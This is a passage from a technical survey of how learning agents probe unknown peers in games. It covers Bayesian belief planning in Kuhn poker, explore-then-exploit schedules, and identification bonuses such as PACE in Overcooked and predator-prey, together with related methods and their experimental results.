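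With two candidate types, the belief is a single number, and a computer can solve the recursion easily. The difficulty comes from the number of beliefs the agent might reach. Even if neither player makes dominated moves, one hand of Kuhn poker can look 14 different ways to player 1, so ten hands can produce about 290 billion records. Against a fixed peer, the order of the hands doesn't matter, which reduces the records to about 1.1 million tallies. In larger games, this reduction isn't enough. Hoehn and colleagues put the number of parameters in a strategy for two-player limit Texas Hold'em on the order of 10¹⁸, and a belief is a probability distribution over all the values those parameters could take. When an episode has many moves, the agent also has to plan within it while uncertain about the hidden state of the game.

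### Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's model

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, applied this kind of planning to agents that don't know each other's strategies and don't know the game's payoffs either. Their agent's belief state has four parts: a distribution over possible games, a distribution over the other agents' strategies, the current state of the game, and as much of the history as those strategies depend on. An action then matters in four ways:

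- the immediate reward it brings;
- what it teaches the agent about the environment;
- what it teaches the agent about the other agents' strategies;
- how it changes what the other agents do later.

In the Kuhn example, the agent knows the rules and the peer never changes, so a probe's value depends only on the immediate reward and what the agent learns about the peer's strategy. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's framework also allows strategies that depend on history, including those that involve learning.

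Chalkiadakis and Boutilier considered the full recursion generally infeasible to solve and proposed two approximations. In one, the agent looks a single step ahead. For each action, it considers every possible outcome, updates its belief, and then assumes the belief will never change again. The 13-hand threshold above relies on the same assumption.

One-step lookahead can miss a worthwhile probe. Suppose the ego agent starts with a uniform belief about η instead of two candidates, as in the greedy trap. One observed fold lowers the mean from 1/2 to exactly 1/3, where bluffing and passing with the Jack earn the same. One call raises it to 2/3, where never betting is still the best reply. A single observation is worth nothing, so an agent that looks one observation ahead would never bluff, however long the match. Certainty about η would still be worth 0.031 chips a hand. Two folds in a row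 would make the bluff profitable, so an agent that looked two observations ahead would start probing in a match of roughly 50 hands.

The other approximation has the opposite fault of exaggerating the benefit of exploring, because it treats a single trial of an action as enough to reveal the action's true value. The agent samples a few possible versions of the game, solves each one given its belief about the others' strategies, and calculates what it would gain by learning an action's true value. The gain is positive only if the action that looked best turns out to be worse than the runner-up, or another action turns out to be better than the one that looked best. The agent adds the average gain to the action's estimated value and picks the action with the highest total. In the two-candidate example, an agent that expected one bluff to reveal η would bluff with only four hands left.

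### The penalty game

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested both methods on a coordination game with the following average payoffs, which both players receive.

| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b₀** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **b₁** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **b₂** | k | 0 | 10 |

The players earn 10 a round if they agree on either of two corners, but incur a penalty k if they aim for different ones. The middle square is safe and gives 2.

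The experiments used a discount factor instead of a fixed number of rounds, so each round counted for a constant fraction of the one before. A factor of 0.95 gives the future about as much total weight as 20 undiscounted rounds, and a factor of 0.75 about as much as four.

With k = −20 and a discount factor of 0.95, three earlier algorithms designed to reach the best equilibrium did so in nearly all of their 30 runs, but they earned much less discounted reward than the Bayesian agents because they incurred so many penalties on the way. The perfect-information method reached a 10-point equilibrium in 25 runs. One-step lookahead reached one in 14 and settled for the safe square in the other 16. WoLF-PHC, a general learning algorithm with no special method for coordination, also beat the three specialised algorithms. With a discount factor of 0.75, it even beat the perfect-information method.

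A larger penalty made the Bayesian agents more cautious. At k = −100, Bayesian agents with good prior knowledge of the possible rewards settled on the safe square in 22 or 23 of 30 runs, depending on the approximation. Two of the other algorithms reached a 10-point equilibrium every time but still scored far lower. The caution is understandable because, compared with the safe square, a failure to coordinate loses 102 points and a success gains 8. It takes about 13 successful rounds to make up for one failure, out of an effective horizon of 20.

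These experiments support the case for weighing the reward lost to exploration, but they are a weak test of probing peers. In the penalty game, each player sees the other's move every round whatever it plays, so no move reveals more about the partner than another. The agents gave up reward mostly to learn the payoffs. They also assumed that the partner draws its moves from fixed frequencies, which rules out influencing it.

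In another test, two agents could collect 2 points immediately or cooperate along a chain of five states to reach a reward of 10. The perfect-information method found the optimal policy in 7 of 30 runs with a discount factor of 0.99 and in 3 of 30 with 0.75. The difference is in the expected direction, since a longer future justifies more exploration, but it is too small to prove much.

### Explore first, exploit later

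A simpler approach divides the match into two phases. In Hoehn and colleagues' experiments, player 1 explores until a chosen hand, then stops learning and plays the best response to its estimate of (η, ξ) for the rest of the match. The exploring policy, which they call balanced, always bets with the Jack, always calls with the Queen, and bets with the King half the time. They picked six opponents at random, one from each best-response region, and averaged the results over 8,000 simulated matches.

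Against the opponent reported in most detail, with η = 0.17 and ξ = 0.2, player 1 needed about 200 hands of exploration before its reply was close to the best one. Against most of the other opponents, it needed several hundred. A learner that did not model the opponent, but shifted towards the replies that had won most, had not reached the maximum after 900 hands. Twenty years later, Ganzfried still described the effectiveness of opponent modelling in games with hidden information as "quite limited".

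Player 1 could still profit long before its model was accurate. Switching from exploration to exploitation at about hand 50 gave close to the highest total winnings in matches of 50, 100, 200 and 400 hands. This held even in the 50-hand match, where it meant never exploiting at all, because balanced exploration loses only about 0.02 chips a hand against this opponent, or one chip over the match.

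Exploring can cost far more chips against other opponents. *The Effectiveness of Opponent Modelling in a Small Imperfect Information Game* (Hoehn, 2006) gives the payoffs for a nearly identical set of six opponents. Player 1 initially guesses that η = ξ = 0.5. The table compares the reply to that guess with the best response and with balanced exploration, in chips per hand.

| Peer (η, ξ) | Reply to the initial guess | Best response | Balanced exploration |
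|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.29) | −0.029 | 0.038 | −0.262 |
| (0.75, 0.80) | 0.096 | 0.100 | −0.113 |
| (0.67, 0.40) | −0.011 | 0.011 | −0.178 |
| (0.17, 0.20) | −0.103 | 0.050 | −0.019 |
| (0.25, 0.17) | −0.104 | 0.028 | −0.063 |
| (0.25, 0.67) | 0.021 | 0.097 | 0.063 |

The most that information can add per hand is the best response's payoff minus the payoff of the reply to the initial guess. Against the peer at (0.67, 0.40), that is 0.022 chips, or 4.4 chips over 200 hands. Exploring earns 0.167 chips less per hand than the reply to the initial guess, so 27 hands of it would use up the entire gain. Against the peer at (0.17, 0.20), exploring earns more than that reply.

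A 2008 appendix by Hoehn and colleagues shows the results for all six opponents. Switching near hand 50 is generally reasonable, but in a 200-hand match against the opponents at (0.75, 0.80) and (0.67, 0.40), player 1 does best to skip learning. That advice is hard to use because player 1 doesn't know beforehand that its guess is good.

Early evidence can make play worse. Against the peer at (0.75, 0.80), Hoehn found that the expected payoff of player 1's reply fell from 0.096 to 0.060 chips a hand after eight hands of observation, and had recovered only to 0.077 by hand 20. By the eighth hand, unlucky observations had led player 1 to a bad reply in nearly a quarter of the 30,000 simulated matches. Information never lowers an agent's expected payoff on average over the peers it thinks it might meet, but it can lower the payoff against a particular peer the agent had already guessed correctly.

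Strong initial beliefs slowed recovery from bad guesses. When Hoehn gave player 1 a bad guess with the weight of two observations, player 1's payoff had nearly caught up by hand 50. With the weight of 20 observations, player 1 still hadn't fully recovered by hand 200 against the peer at (0.80, 0.29).

Hoehn also tested a deliberately bad move as a probe, this time with player 2 as the learner. When player 1 passes and player 2 holds the King, betting is the stronger move, but it may make player 1 fold without showing a card, while passing guarantees a showdown. A player 2 that passed here a quarter of the time earned less against all four test opponents than one that explored by betting aggressively, and it also learned more slowly. Passing let player 2 see more of player 1's cards but gave player 1 fewer bets to respond to, so player 2 learned less about how often player 1 calls with the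 Queen.

### When information is free

Player 1 has one equilibrium policy for each value of γ, its probability of betting the King. With any of these policies, η and ξ cancel out of the payoff formula, leaving −1/18. The peer's habits don't change player 1's average payoff, but they still affect what player 1 sees. So player 1 can choose among these policies based only on what they reveal about the peer.

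Hoehn calculated how often a hand shows the peer's decision and leaves no doubt about its card. The probability per hand is γ/18 for the decision whether to call with the Queen and (1 − γ)/6 for the decision whether to bluff with the Jack. Both equal 1/24 at γ = 0.75. At γ = 0 the peer never has to decide whether to call. Hoehn tested these policies against random opponents from whom a perfect reply would win 0.056 chips a hand. When player 1 explored with γ = 0, its reply won only about 0.01 chips a hand, even after hundreds of hands. Values of 0.5 and above did much better, and about equally well. Hoehn and colleagues later judged γ = 1 the most reliable choice, but didn't expect any single equilibrium policy to be best for exploring in larger versions of poker.

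Balanced exploration reveals the peer's decision with the Queen in one hand in six rather than one in 24, but it lost an average of 0.091 chips a hand against the same random opponents, compared with 0.056 for equilibrium play. It still won more in total over 200 hands, provided that player 1 switched to exploitation at about hand 30 instead of hand 45. But it is riskier, because a peer that happened to play the best reply to it would win 0.417 chips a hand.

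Gathering information through equilibrium play reduces an agent's winnings unless it would otherwise have played another equilibrium policy. The ego agent in the example at the start of this section already earns 0.100 chips a hand because it knows that the peer bluffs too often. If it moved to an equilibrium policy, it would earn 0.156 chips a hand less, almost twice the loss from bluffing with every Jack, and would see fewer of the peer's decisions with the Queen.

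### Training for different horizons

An agent that learns by trial and error, rather than by calculating the value of a probe, should also explore more if it trains on longer matches. Ma and colleagues tested this with PACE, their method for training agents to probe. They trained separate agents on Kuhn poker matches of 20, 50, 100 and 150 episodes, then tested each agent on every length. The average returns in chips per episode for the three longer tests were as follows.

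| Tested on | Trained on 20 | Trained on 50 | Trained on 100 | Trained on 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 episodes | 0.039 ± 0.001 | 0.040 ± 0.003 | 0.040 ± 0.004 | 0.038 ± 0.002 |
| 100 episodes | 0.044 ± 0.003 | 0.047 ± 0.003 | 0.049 ± 0.003 | 0.048 ± 0.002 |
| 150 episodes | 0.046 ± 0.004 | 0.050 ± 0.002 | 0.053 ± 0.004 | 0.053 ± 0.002 |

In tests of 20 episodes, the agent trained on 20 scored highest, at 0.029. Ma and colleagues point out that at every test length, the agent trained on that length scored highest. They conclude that agents trained on short matches exploit early, while agents trained on long ones give up early returns to learn more.

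The pattern fits the theory, but many of the differences are too small to be strong evidence. In the 50-episode test, all four agents are within 0.002 of each other, which is less than some of the error margins, and two of the best scores are ties. The clearest difference is in the 150-episode test, where training on 20 episodes instead of 150 lowers the score by 0.007 an episode, or about one chip over the whole match. For agents trained on 50 episodes or more, the exact training length hardly mattered. This resembles Hoehn and colleagues' finding that one switching point worked for matches of very different lengths. The diminishing value of each extra observation probably helps explain both results. In the two-candidate example, the first observation provides 60% of the value of certainty.

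### Information that cannot change the reply

Information gain measures how much a probe is expected to reduce uncertainty about the peer's type. It is usually expressed in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. It does not account for what the agent could do with the information.

Suppose a peer always bluffs with the Jack (ξ = 1). Passing the King is then always at least as good as betting it, so the agent only has to decide whether to bluff with the Jack, which is worthwhile if the peer calls with the Queen less than a third of the time (η < 1/3). If η is equally likely to be 40% or 95%, observing one decision with the Queen yields 0.28 bits but has no value, because the agent shouldn't bluff against either type. If η is instead equally likely to be 20% or 50%, the observation yields only 0.07 bits, but seeing a fold would make the bluff worthwhile.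 The observation therefore adds 0.006 chips to the expected earnings from every later hand. An agent that chose between these two observations by information gain would choose the first, which can't improve its play.

In Kuhn poker, then, the only thing worth learning about the peer is which of the six best-response regions it is in. Even that may not be worth learning near a boundary, where the replies on either side earn almost the same. Against Hoehn's peer at (0.75, 0.80), for example, the best reply passes with the King and earns 0.100 chips a hand, while the reply from the neighbouring region bets the King and earns 0.092, a difference of less than two chips over a 200-hand match. To choose between them, player 1 has to know whether the peer calls with the Queen more or less often than it bluffs with the Jack. Measuring η alone to within 0.05 takes about 75 observed decisions with the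 Queen, or roughly 450 hands if player 1 bets every Jack.

How accurate a model needs to be, and so how much an improvement is worth, may also depend on how the agent plans with it. Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, varied the accuracy of an opponent model in a simple real-time strategy game. A planner that evolves whole sequences of moves was much more sensitive to the model's accuracy than one that searches a tree of simulated continuations.

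## Training an agent to probe with a reward for identification

In most games the recursion over beliefs is too large to solve, so researchers instead train a neural network over many matches to play against unknown peers. In principle, this can produce probing without any special encouragement, because training reinforces behaviour that increases total reward over the whole match, even if it loses reward early on. But the agent may never learn that probing increases its total reward. PACE, the method of Ma and colleagues, addresses this by giving the agent a temporary bonus for identifying its peer.

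### How training can miss a useful probe

Ma and colleagues' version of Overcooked, a cooking video game that researchers often use to study teamwork, illustrates the problem. The ego agent works in the left half of a kitchen, where it chops ingredients and assembles dishes. Its partner in the right half serves the dishes, and the two pass items over a counter. A wall also splits the kitchen into an upper and a lower room, and each agent sees only the room it is in. The game has six ingredients and nine recipes, and each partner handles only the ingredients and dishes that fit its favourite recipe.

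The ego agent can find out what the partner prefers by walking into the lower room and looking. The trip leads to reward only if the agent can also interpret what it sees and then cook the right dish. Early in training it can do neither, so the trip wastes time and the agent stops making it. It then lacks the observations it needs to learn those skills. Ma and colleagues found that, without an incentive to explore, training quickly settles on never visiting the lower room. This resembles the greedy trap in Kuhn poker, but here training itself gets stuck, and the trained agent makes the same mistake in every match.

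### From a record of play to a bonus

PACE begins with a context encoder, which compresses the ego agent's record into a vector z of fixed length:

z = g( (1/N) Σₙ (1/Tₙ) Σₜ f(oₙ,ₜ, aₙ,ₜ) ).

Here N is the number of episodes so far, Tₙ is the number of steps in episode n, and f and g are small neural networks. The network f turns each observation-action pair into a vector. The encoder averages these vectors over the steps of each episode, then over episodes, and applies g to the result.

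Averaging discards the order of events, which matters little against a fixed peer in Kuhn poker. It also discards the amount of evidence. Five folds in 10 hands and 50 folds in 100 produce the same vector if everything else is in proportion, although the second record is much stronger evidence. In Kuhn poker, the agent's only other input is 13 numbers that encode the stage of the hand, its own card and any card the peer has shown. The agent therefore has only indirect signs of how certain it should be or how many hands remain.

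A second network, the identifier h, takes z as input and assigns a probability to each peer in the training pool. Its training loss is the cross-entropy −log h(z)ᵢ, where i is the index of the peer in the game, averaged over peers if there are several. The same loss trains the encoder. The identifier can learn before the agent earns any reward, because the training program chooses the peer and can therefore supply the correct index. The records come from the current policy's games, so the identifier learns from the kind of play that the policy now produces.

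The purpose of the identifier is to estimate how much a record reveals. Ma and colleagues want the agent to maximise the mutual information between the peer ψ and the context C,

I(ψ; C) = H(ψ) − H(ψ | C) = H(ψ) + E[log P(ψ | C)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This is the expected information gain from the whole record. H(ψ) depends only on the pool. It is 5.3 bits for 40 equally likely peers, whatever the agent does. The agent can therefore raise the mutual information only by producing records that make the true peer's probability high, and the identifier provides an estimate of that probability.

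The bonus is simply the probability that the identifier gives to the true peer. At every step, the agent's training reward is

r + c · h(z)ᵢ,

where r is the ordinary reward and c sets the size of the bonus. Because the agent collects the bonus at every step, it earns more by identifying the peer early.

Ma and colleagues use the probability instead of its logarithm because the probability stays between 0 and 1. As a result, most of the bonus comes from the last stages of identification. Suppose the evidence repeatedly rules out half of the remaining candidates. Each halving raises the logarithm of the true peer's probability by one bit. But going from 40 candidates to 20 raises the probability itself only from 0.025 to 0.05, while going from two to one raises it from 0.5 to 1.

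The coefficient c starts at 0.01 in Kuhn poker and 0.2 in Overcooked, which makes the bonus about as large as the ordinary reward, and then falls linearly to zero. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the policy and the encoder together on the return from all N episodes joined end to end. A loss in the first episode can therefore be worthwhile if it leads to larger gains in later ones.

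### Why the probing outlasts the bonus

PACE can't use the bonus after training because calculating it requires the peer's true identity. In a real match, the agent is still trying to find out that identity, and the peer may not be in the training pool.

The agent continues to probe because its policy is by then a fixed rule that maps the current observation and z to an action. When the record is empty or uninformative, the rule selects the probing moves that training reinforced. As the record fills, it selects replies suited to the peer.

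The gradual decay also removes some probes, because as c shrinks, further training tends to eliminate those that don't increase the ordinary reward. In Kuhn poker, c reaches zero after 4 million of 5 million training steps, and in Overcooked after 25 million of 30 million, so the last stage trains on ordinary reward alone. By then the Overcooked agent can interpret what it sees in the lower room, and the trip is worth making for the dishes it leads to. In the third test game, a chase, c reaches zero only when training ends, so the agent has less opportunity to unlearn probes that served only to collect the bonus.

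### Results in three games

Ma and colleagues compared PACE with five other methods:

- Generalist is a recurrent network that remembers earlier episodes but has no model of the peer.
- LIAM is the passive method described earlier, and LIAMX is a version of it that also remembers earlier episodes.
- LILI, which Xie and colleagues published in 2021, encodes only the previous episode. It learns to predict the next observation and reward, and so treats the peer as part of the way the environment behaves.
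- GSCU, which Fu and colleagues published in 2022, plays greedily when it is sure of its opponent model and conservatively when it isn't. Unlike PACE, it sees the peer's observations and actions after each episode.

The oracle in the table is a best response designed separately for each test peer. The margins are standard deviations over three training runs.

| Method | Kuhn poker (chips per hand) | Overcooked (success rate) | Predator-prey (reward) |
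|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.077 | 1.0 | −2.82 |
| PACE | 0.047 ± 0.004 | 0.553 ± 0.029 | −3.93 ± 0.04 |
| LIAMX | 0.027 ± 0.008 | 0.099 ± 0.009 | −4.34 ± 0.08 |
| LILI | 0.025 ± 0.001 | 0.090 ± 0.007 | −4.71 ± 0.09 |
| LIAM | 0.024 ± 0.001 | 0.054 ± 0.027 | −4.62 ± 0.02 |
| Generalist | 0.012 ± 0.016 | 0.111 ± 0.016 | −4.73 ± 0.03 |
| GSCU | −0.041 ± 0.021 | 0.100 ± 0.005 | −4.72 ± 0.05 |

PACE beat every baseline in all three games. It closed half of the gap between the best baseline and the oracle in Overcooked, 40% in Kuhn poker and about a quarter in predator-prey. Three runs is a small sample, but the difference in Overcooked is far too large to be chance variation between runs.

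### Kuhn poker

The peers in Kuhn poker were policies with randomly chosen parameters (η, ξ), 40 for training and 10 new ones for testing, and each match lasted 100 hands. PACE won about 4.7 chips per match, compared with 2.7 for LIAMX and 7.7 for the oracle. GSCU lost about 4.1 chips per match, close to the 5.6 that player 1 loses with an equilibrium policy against any of these peers. Ma and colleagues explain that GSCU sometimes falls back on the equilibrium policy, which is not designed to exploit the opponent.

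During the first ten hands, PACE reached a showdown about 64% of the time, while LILI's rate stayed near 60% for the whole match. Ma and colleagues interpret the higher rate as deliberate exploration that gives up some early reward. The difference is weak evidence for this because it is less than half an extra showdown in ten hands.

The showdown rate is also a poor measure of exploration. The greedy player that never bets reaches a showdown in five out of six deals but learns nothing about η. Hoehn and colleagues' balanced exploration, which reveals η, would reach one in about 79% of hands against an average opponent. PACE's winnings rose throughout the match, while those of most baselines stayed near their starting level, and this is better evidence that PACE learned about its opponents.

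### The kitchen with a wall

In Overcooked, Ma and colleagues trained each agent with 18 partners and tested it with 9 others, for five episodes each. PACE succeeded in 55.3% of episodes. No baseline exceeded 11%, roughly the success rate of an agent that always cooks the same one of the nine dishes.

GSCU's failure shows how caution can prevent an agent from learning. Its general-purpose conservative policy rarely makes the dish the partner wants in this game. A partner that sees nothing it likes stands still most of the time, which reveals little about its preferences. GSCU therefore remains unsure and keeps playing conservatively. Access to the partner's observations and actions after each episode doesn't help much, because they mostly show the partner standing still.

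To find out which part of PACE was responsible for its success, Ma and colleagues removed parts of it and trained again.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full PACE | 0.553 ± 0.029 |
| Identifier but no bonus | 0.173 ± 0.016 |
| Neither identifier nor bonus | 0.143 ± 0.020 |

The identifier improves the encoder even without the bonus, but this added only 0.03 to the success rate. Nearly all of the improvement came from the bonus changing how the agent behaved. Full PACE visited the lower room about once per five-episode match, whereas the other two versions failed to explore it. This is the most direct evidence that the bonus produces a useful probe. Ma and colleagues report this ablation only for Overcooked, so it is unclear how much of PACE's smaller lead in the other games comes from the bonus.

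The bonus wasn't enough if the agent discounted future rewards too heavily. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per step, the agent learned a short-sighted policy and didn't explore, because an episode lasts dozens of steps and a reward 50 steps away counts for only half a percent of its value. With γ = 0.99 the same reward counts for 61%, and this setting worked best. With γ = 0.999 it counts for 95%, and the agent still explored, but training became unstable.

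When Ma and colleagues replaced PACE's averaging encoder with a more powerful one, a transformer, the success rate in training fell far below PACE's. The transformer's identification loss dropped quickly at first and then rose. They suspect that the network memorised the current batch of games instead of learning to recognise peers. If so, the bonus would also be unreliable, because it is only as accurate as the identifier.

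### Predators and watchtowers

The third game has two predators and two prey. The ego agent is one of the predators. The other always chases the same prey, and each prey runs back and forth along a fixed path. The predators lose reward at every step in proportion to the distance between each prey and the nearest predator, so the ego agent should follow whichever prey its partner ignores. It can see only a small circle around itself unless it is touching one of four watchtowers near the corners of the map. It can then see the whole map, but visiting a watchtower earns no immediate reward.

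Ma and colleagues trained on 16 combinations of peers and tested on 24 others in which the prey followed new paths. Each match had five episodes of up to 40 steps. PACE scored −3.93, LIAMX −4.34 and every other baseline −4.6 or lower. With five peers instead of three, PACE's lead over LIAMX grew slightly, from 0.41 to 0.47.

LIAMX was the only baseline that adapted here. A predator sees some of what it needs to know while chasing prey, so remembering earlier episodes helps even without deliberate exploration. In the kitchen, an agent that never enters the lower room misses most of what it needs to know, and LIAMX did no better than the other baselines.

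### What the bonus pays for

The identifier's labels are the individual peers in the pool, so the bonus also rewards telling apart peers that have the same best response. If the 40 training peers in Kuhn poker were spread evenly over the six best-response regions, an agent that knew only the region would assign the true peer a probability of 0.15. Identifying the region would therefore raise the bonus from 0.025 to 0.15, and the rest of the increase, up to 1, would come from distinctions that can't change the best response.

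The kitchen has a milder form of the same problem. Each partner has a favourite recipe and two settings that affect how it moves: how often it walks sideways when going up or down would be just as short, and how often it acts at random. The 18 training partners share nine recipes, with about two partners per recipe, so an agent that knew only the recipe would collect about half the maximum bonus. It could get the rest by studying how its partner moves.

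This probably did little lasting harm, because the bonus was temporary. In Kuhn poker it was also small: at its initial size, it could add only a chip or two over 100 hands. A more direct solution would be to label the training peers by their best response, so that the bonus rewards only distinctions that affect play. That would require knowing the best responses in advance, which are easy to compute in Kuhn poker but computationally demanding in most other games. Ma and colleagues suggest that other identification tasks might work better.

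All the peers in these experiments follow rules that the researchers wrote. Each kitchen partner has one favourite recipe, so identifying the partner is almost the same as knowing what to cook. People's preferences may be less simple, although PACE had a similar success rate in a small test with human partners.

### Learning to probe from reward alone

A Bayes-optimal agent needs no such bonus. In *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021) tried to train one directly. Their method, MeLIBA, uses an encoder to turn the play so far into an approximate belief about the peer, expressed as a mean and a variance for each of several hidden variables. Some of these variables describe the peer's lasting character, and others describe its current internal state, such as how often it has seen the ego agent cooperate. A decoder learns to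 predict the peer's future actions from this belief.

The policy receives the means and variances along with the game state, so it has a measure of its own uncertainty, which PACE's averages don't directly provide. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains it to maximise the game's reward.

Zintgraf and colleagues first tested MeLIBA on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 1 point if both swerve and loses 1 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets nothing and the other gets 8. The peer is one of three types, which swerve after the ego agent has swerved one, two or three times in a row. A match lasts 13 rounds.

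After the ego agent's first swerve, if the types are equally likely, going straight in the second round would earn 8 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 2 points on average, while swerving again would earn only a third of a point. But going straight would restart the count for the two more patient types. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore keeps swerving until the peer swerves too, which reveals the peer's type. From then on, it swerves just often enough to make the peer swerve, and goes straight in the round when the peer swerves to collect 8 points. Both MeLIBA and RL², a recurrent network trained on reward alone with no model of the peer, learned this policy.

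Modelling the peer mattered more in a second game, where two agents collect coloured coins and the ego agent does best by leaving its peer's preferred colour alone. Averaged over three training runs, MeLIBA scored 10.1, RL² scored 7.7 and a policy that couldn't adapt scored 1.3. The peer was always in view, so the ego agent could learn the peer's preference just by watching.

These results show that an agent can learn to give up reward for information without an identification bonus. However, both games are fully observable, and in Chicken the agent benefits from probing within a few rounds. The walled kitchen is much harder in both respects. Ma and colleagues didn't test MeLIBA there, but their version of PACE without the bonus is fairly similar, with an encoder trained to recognise the peer and a policy trained on the total return. It succeeded 17.3% of the time. The Bayes-optimal policy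 may well include a trip to the lower room, but training won't necessarily find that policy.

An agent can learn a probe more easily if the probe barely interrupts its work and gets a quick response. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for a kitchen with three recipes, where each partner can make only some of them. The agent learned to pick up a single ingredient and hold it while watching the partner's reaction. If the ingredient suited the partner, the partner fetched the matching one after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 if it didn't. In 61% of the episodes where the agent had guessed wrong, it switched to a recipe the partner could make. Biswas and colleagues didn't specify this behaviour in advance. Holding an ingredient takes only a moment and may be the first step of the right recipe, whereas a trip to the lower room interrupts the work.

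Another option is to keep early losses from lowering the agent's total reward. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on matches of three games and rewarded each game by its improvement on the one before. If the results are R₁, R₂ and R₃, the rewards are R₁, R₂ − R₁ and R₃ − R₂, which add up to R₃. Apart from discounting, the total depends only on the last game, so the model can use the first two to probe. This suits a match with a practice period, but not one in which every game counts equally.

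MAGE's results don't establish that it can probe. In Kuhn poker it won 65.6% of its final games, which Yang and colleagues give as the theoretical maximum. But ordinary reinforcement learning also reached 65.6%, and a language model using prompting alone reached 64.8%, so there was almost nothing to gain by adapting. MAGE clearly led in tic-tac-toe, with 67.2% against 60.2% for the next best method, but tic-tac-toe has no hidden information.

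### Later tests of PACE and its alternatives

PACE has done less well in other researchers' experiments, most of all where ordinary play already shows what the partner is doing. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) built a version of PACE as a baseline for five standard Overcooked layouts, which lack the wall that hides the partner. Each agent played 50 episodes with each of 10 to 15 unfamiliar partners.

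| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| CooT | 68.8 |
| HSP | 56.2 |
| HSP with a context encoder | 40.2 |
| PACE | 36.0 |

HSP trains a single recurrent policy with a varied pool of partners. CooT trains a transformer to predict the best response to a partner from the full last five episodes with that partner. Its training doesn't reward probing, but its returns still improved over the first 15 episodes with a new partner, while PACE's barely changed.

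Wang and colleagues suspect that compressing the record into a short vector loses important details, that the identifier misleads the agent about partners unlike those in training, and that training all the parts together is unstable. The encoder seems to have caused most of the drop in return, since adding one to HSP lowered its return by 16 points, while that version and PACE differed by only 4. In Ma and colleagues' design, the policy receives the vector z but not the identifier's guess, so an unfamiliar peer doesn't have to match a particular training peer. The identification task still shapes z, however, and could have led the encoder to emphasize the wrong features.

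Biswas and colleagues also tested PACE and other methods with partners that adapt to the ego agent. PACE succeeded 56% of the time after training only with fixed partners, and 83% after training with adaptive ones. Generalist and LIAMX, which have no identification bonus, reached 87% and 92% after training with the same adaptive partners. In this kitchen, the choice of training partners mattered more than the bonus. In a study with 25 people, teams with PACE delivered the dish in 52.0% of episodes, and teams with NestRL in 79.6%.

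The closest recent relative of PACE's bonus rewards knowledge of the game instead of the peer. Shih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation*, designed an agent called HORIZON for a competition in which two fleets of spaceships play five matches on a partly visible map. The map's hidden rules and scoring tiles stay the same for all five. HORIZON's bonus at each step is the reduction in its uncertainty about them:

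β₁(k) · (fall in entropy of the hidden rules) + β₂(k) · (fall in entropy of the scoring tiles),

where k is the number of the match.

PACE rewards the agent's current level of knowledge at every step, whereas HORIZON rewards only increases in knowledge. PACE's coefficient shrinks during training, while HORIZON's β₁ and β₂ shrink from the first match to the fifth, which directly encourages the agent to explore in early matches and use what it has learned in later ones.

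Without the bonus, HORIZON's win rate over 500 series fell from 72% to 66%, and the improvement in its win rate from the first match to the fifth shrank from 16 percentage points to 8. HORIZON also estimates which of four styles the opponent is playing, but receives no bonus for finding out. Removing that estimate lowered the win rate to 68% and left most of the improvement between matches intact. These results support rewarding an agent for information in general, but they don't show whether HORIZON would benefit from probing its opponents.

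Other recent methods focus on using evidence from ordinary play. *StratFormer* (2026) has the agent play an equilibrium policy while its opponent model trains, so the model learns from whatever equilibrium play reveals. Only afterwards does the agent learn to depart from equilibrium against exploitable opponents. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) groups training partners into types and, during play, keeps checking which type best predicts the partner's next action.

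Better information doesn't help an agent that hasn't learned to use it. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested transformers meant to adapt to new teammates from the record of play. Their returns stayed flat over successive episodes, even when they received the teammates' true actions as input. Probing would only lower such an agent's return, because the agent would give up reward to gather evidence and then play as before.

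## Planning towards situations where candidate strategies differ

An agent trained with PACE has to discover its probes by trial and error. If the ego agent already has a list of strategies that its peer might follow, it can instead calculate where those strategies would lead to different actions, steer the game there, and watch what the peer does.

### Three guesses at one opponent

Park and Kim, in *Opponent Modeling with Incremental Active Learning* (2013), applied this idea to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They represent the peer's strategy as a table that gives its next move for every possible record of the last two rounds. Two players with two moves each can produce 16 such records, so the table has 16 rows. Their method, called estimation-exploration, comes from robotics and alternates between two steps:

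1. In the estimation step, a genetic algorithm searches for a table that reproduces the peer's moves so far. Park and Kim run it three times from different random starts, which gives three candidate tables.
2. In the exploration step, the ego agent finds the row on which the candidates disagree most and plays the moves that this row requires of it. It adds the results to its log and returns to the first step.

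Park and Kim tested the method against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, and against two variants of it. The method predicted the peer's moves well after a few games. When the peer made 10% of its moves at random, seeking out disputed rows gave more accurate predictions than exploring with random moves. They measured only accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the better model was worth the points lost in building it.

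The ego agent controls only half of the record it wants to create, because the other half is the peer's moves. If the peer plays tit-for-tat, for example, its latest move always matches the ego agent's move one round earlier, so 8 of the 16 rows can never occur once play is under way. No data can show which candidates are right about those rows, so the candidates may differ on them indefinitely, and the ego agent may waste its exploration trying to reach them.

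### Nudging a driver

To steer a peer reliably, the ego agent needs a model of how the peer reacts. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built such a model for a self-driving car that can't tell whether a nearby driver is attentive or distracted. At each step the car's planner receives the reward

H(b) − H(b′) + λ · r,

where H(b) is the entropy of the car's current belief, H(b′) is its entropy after the driver reacts, and r is the ordinary driving reward, which includes avoiding collisions. The weight λ sets the balance between them.

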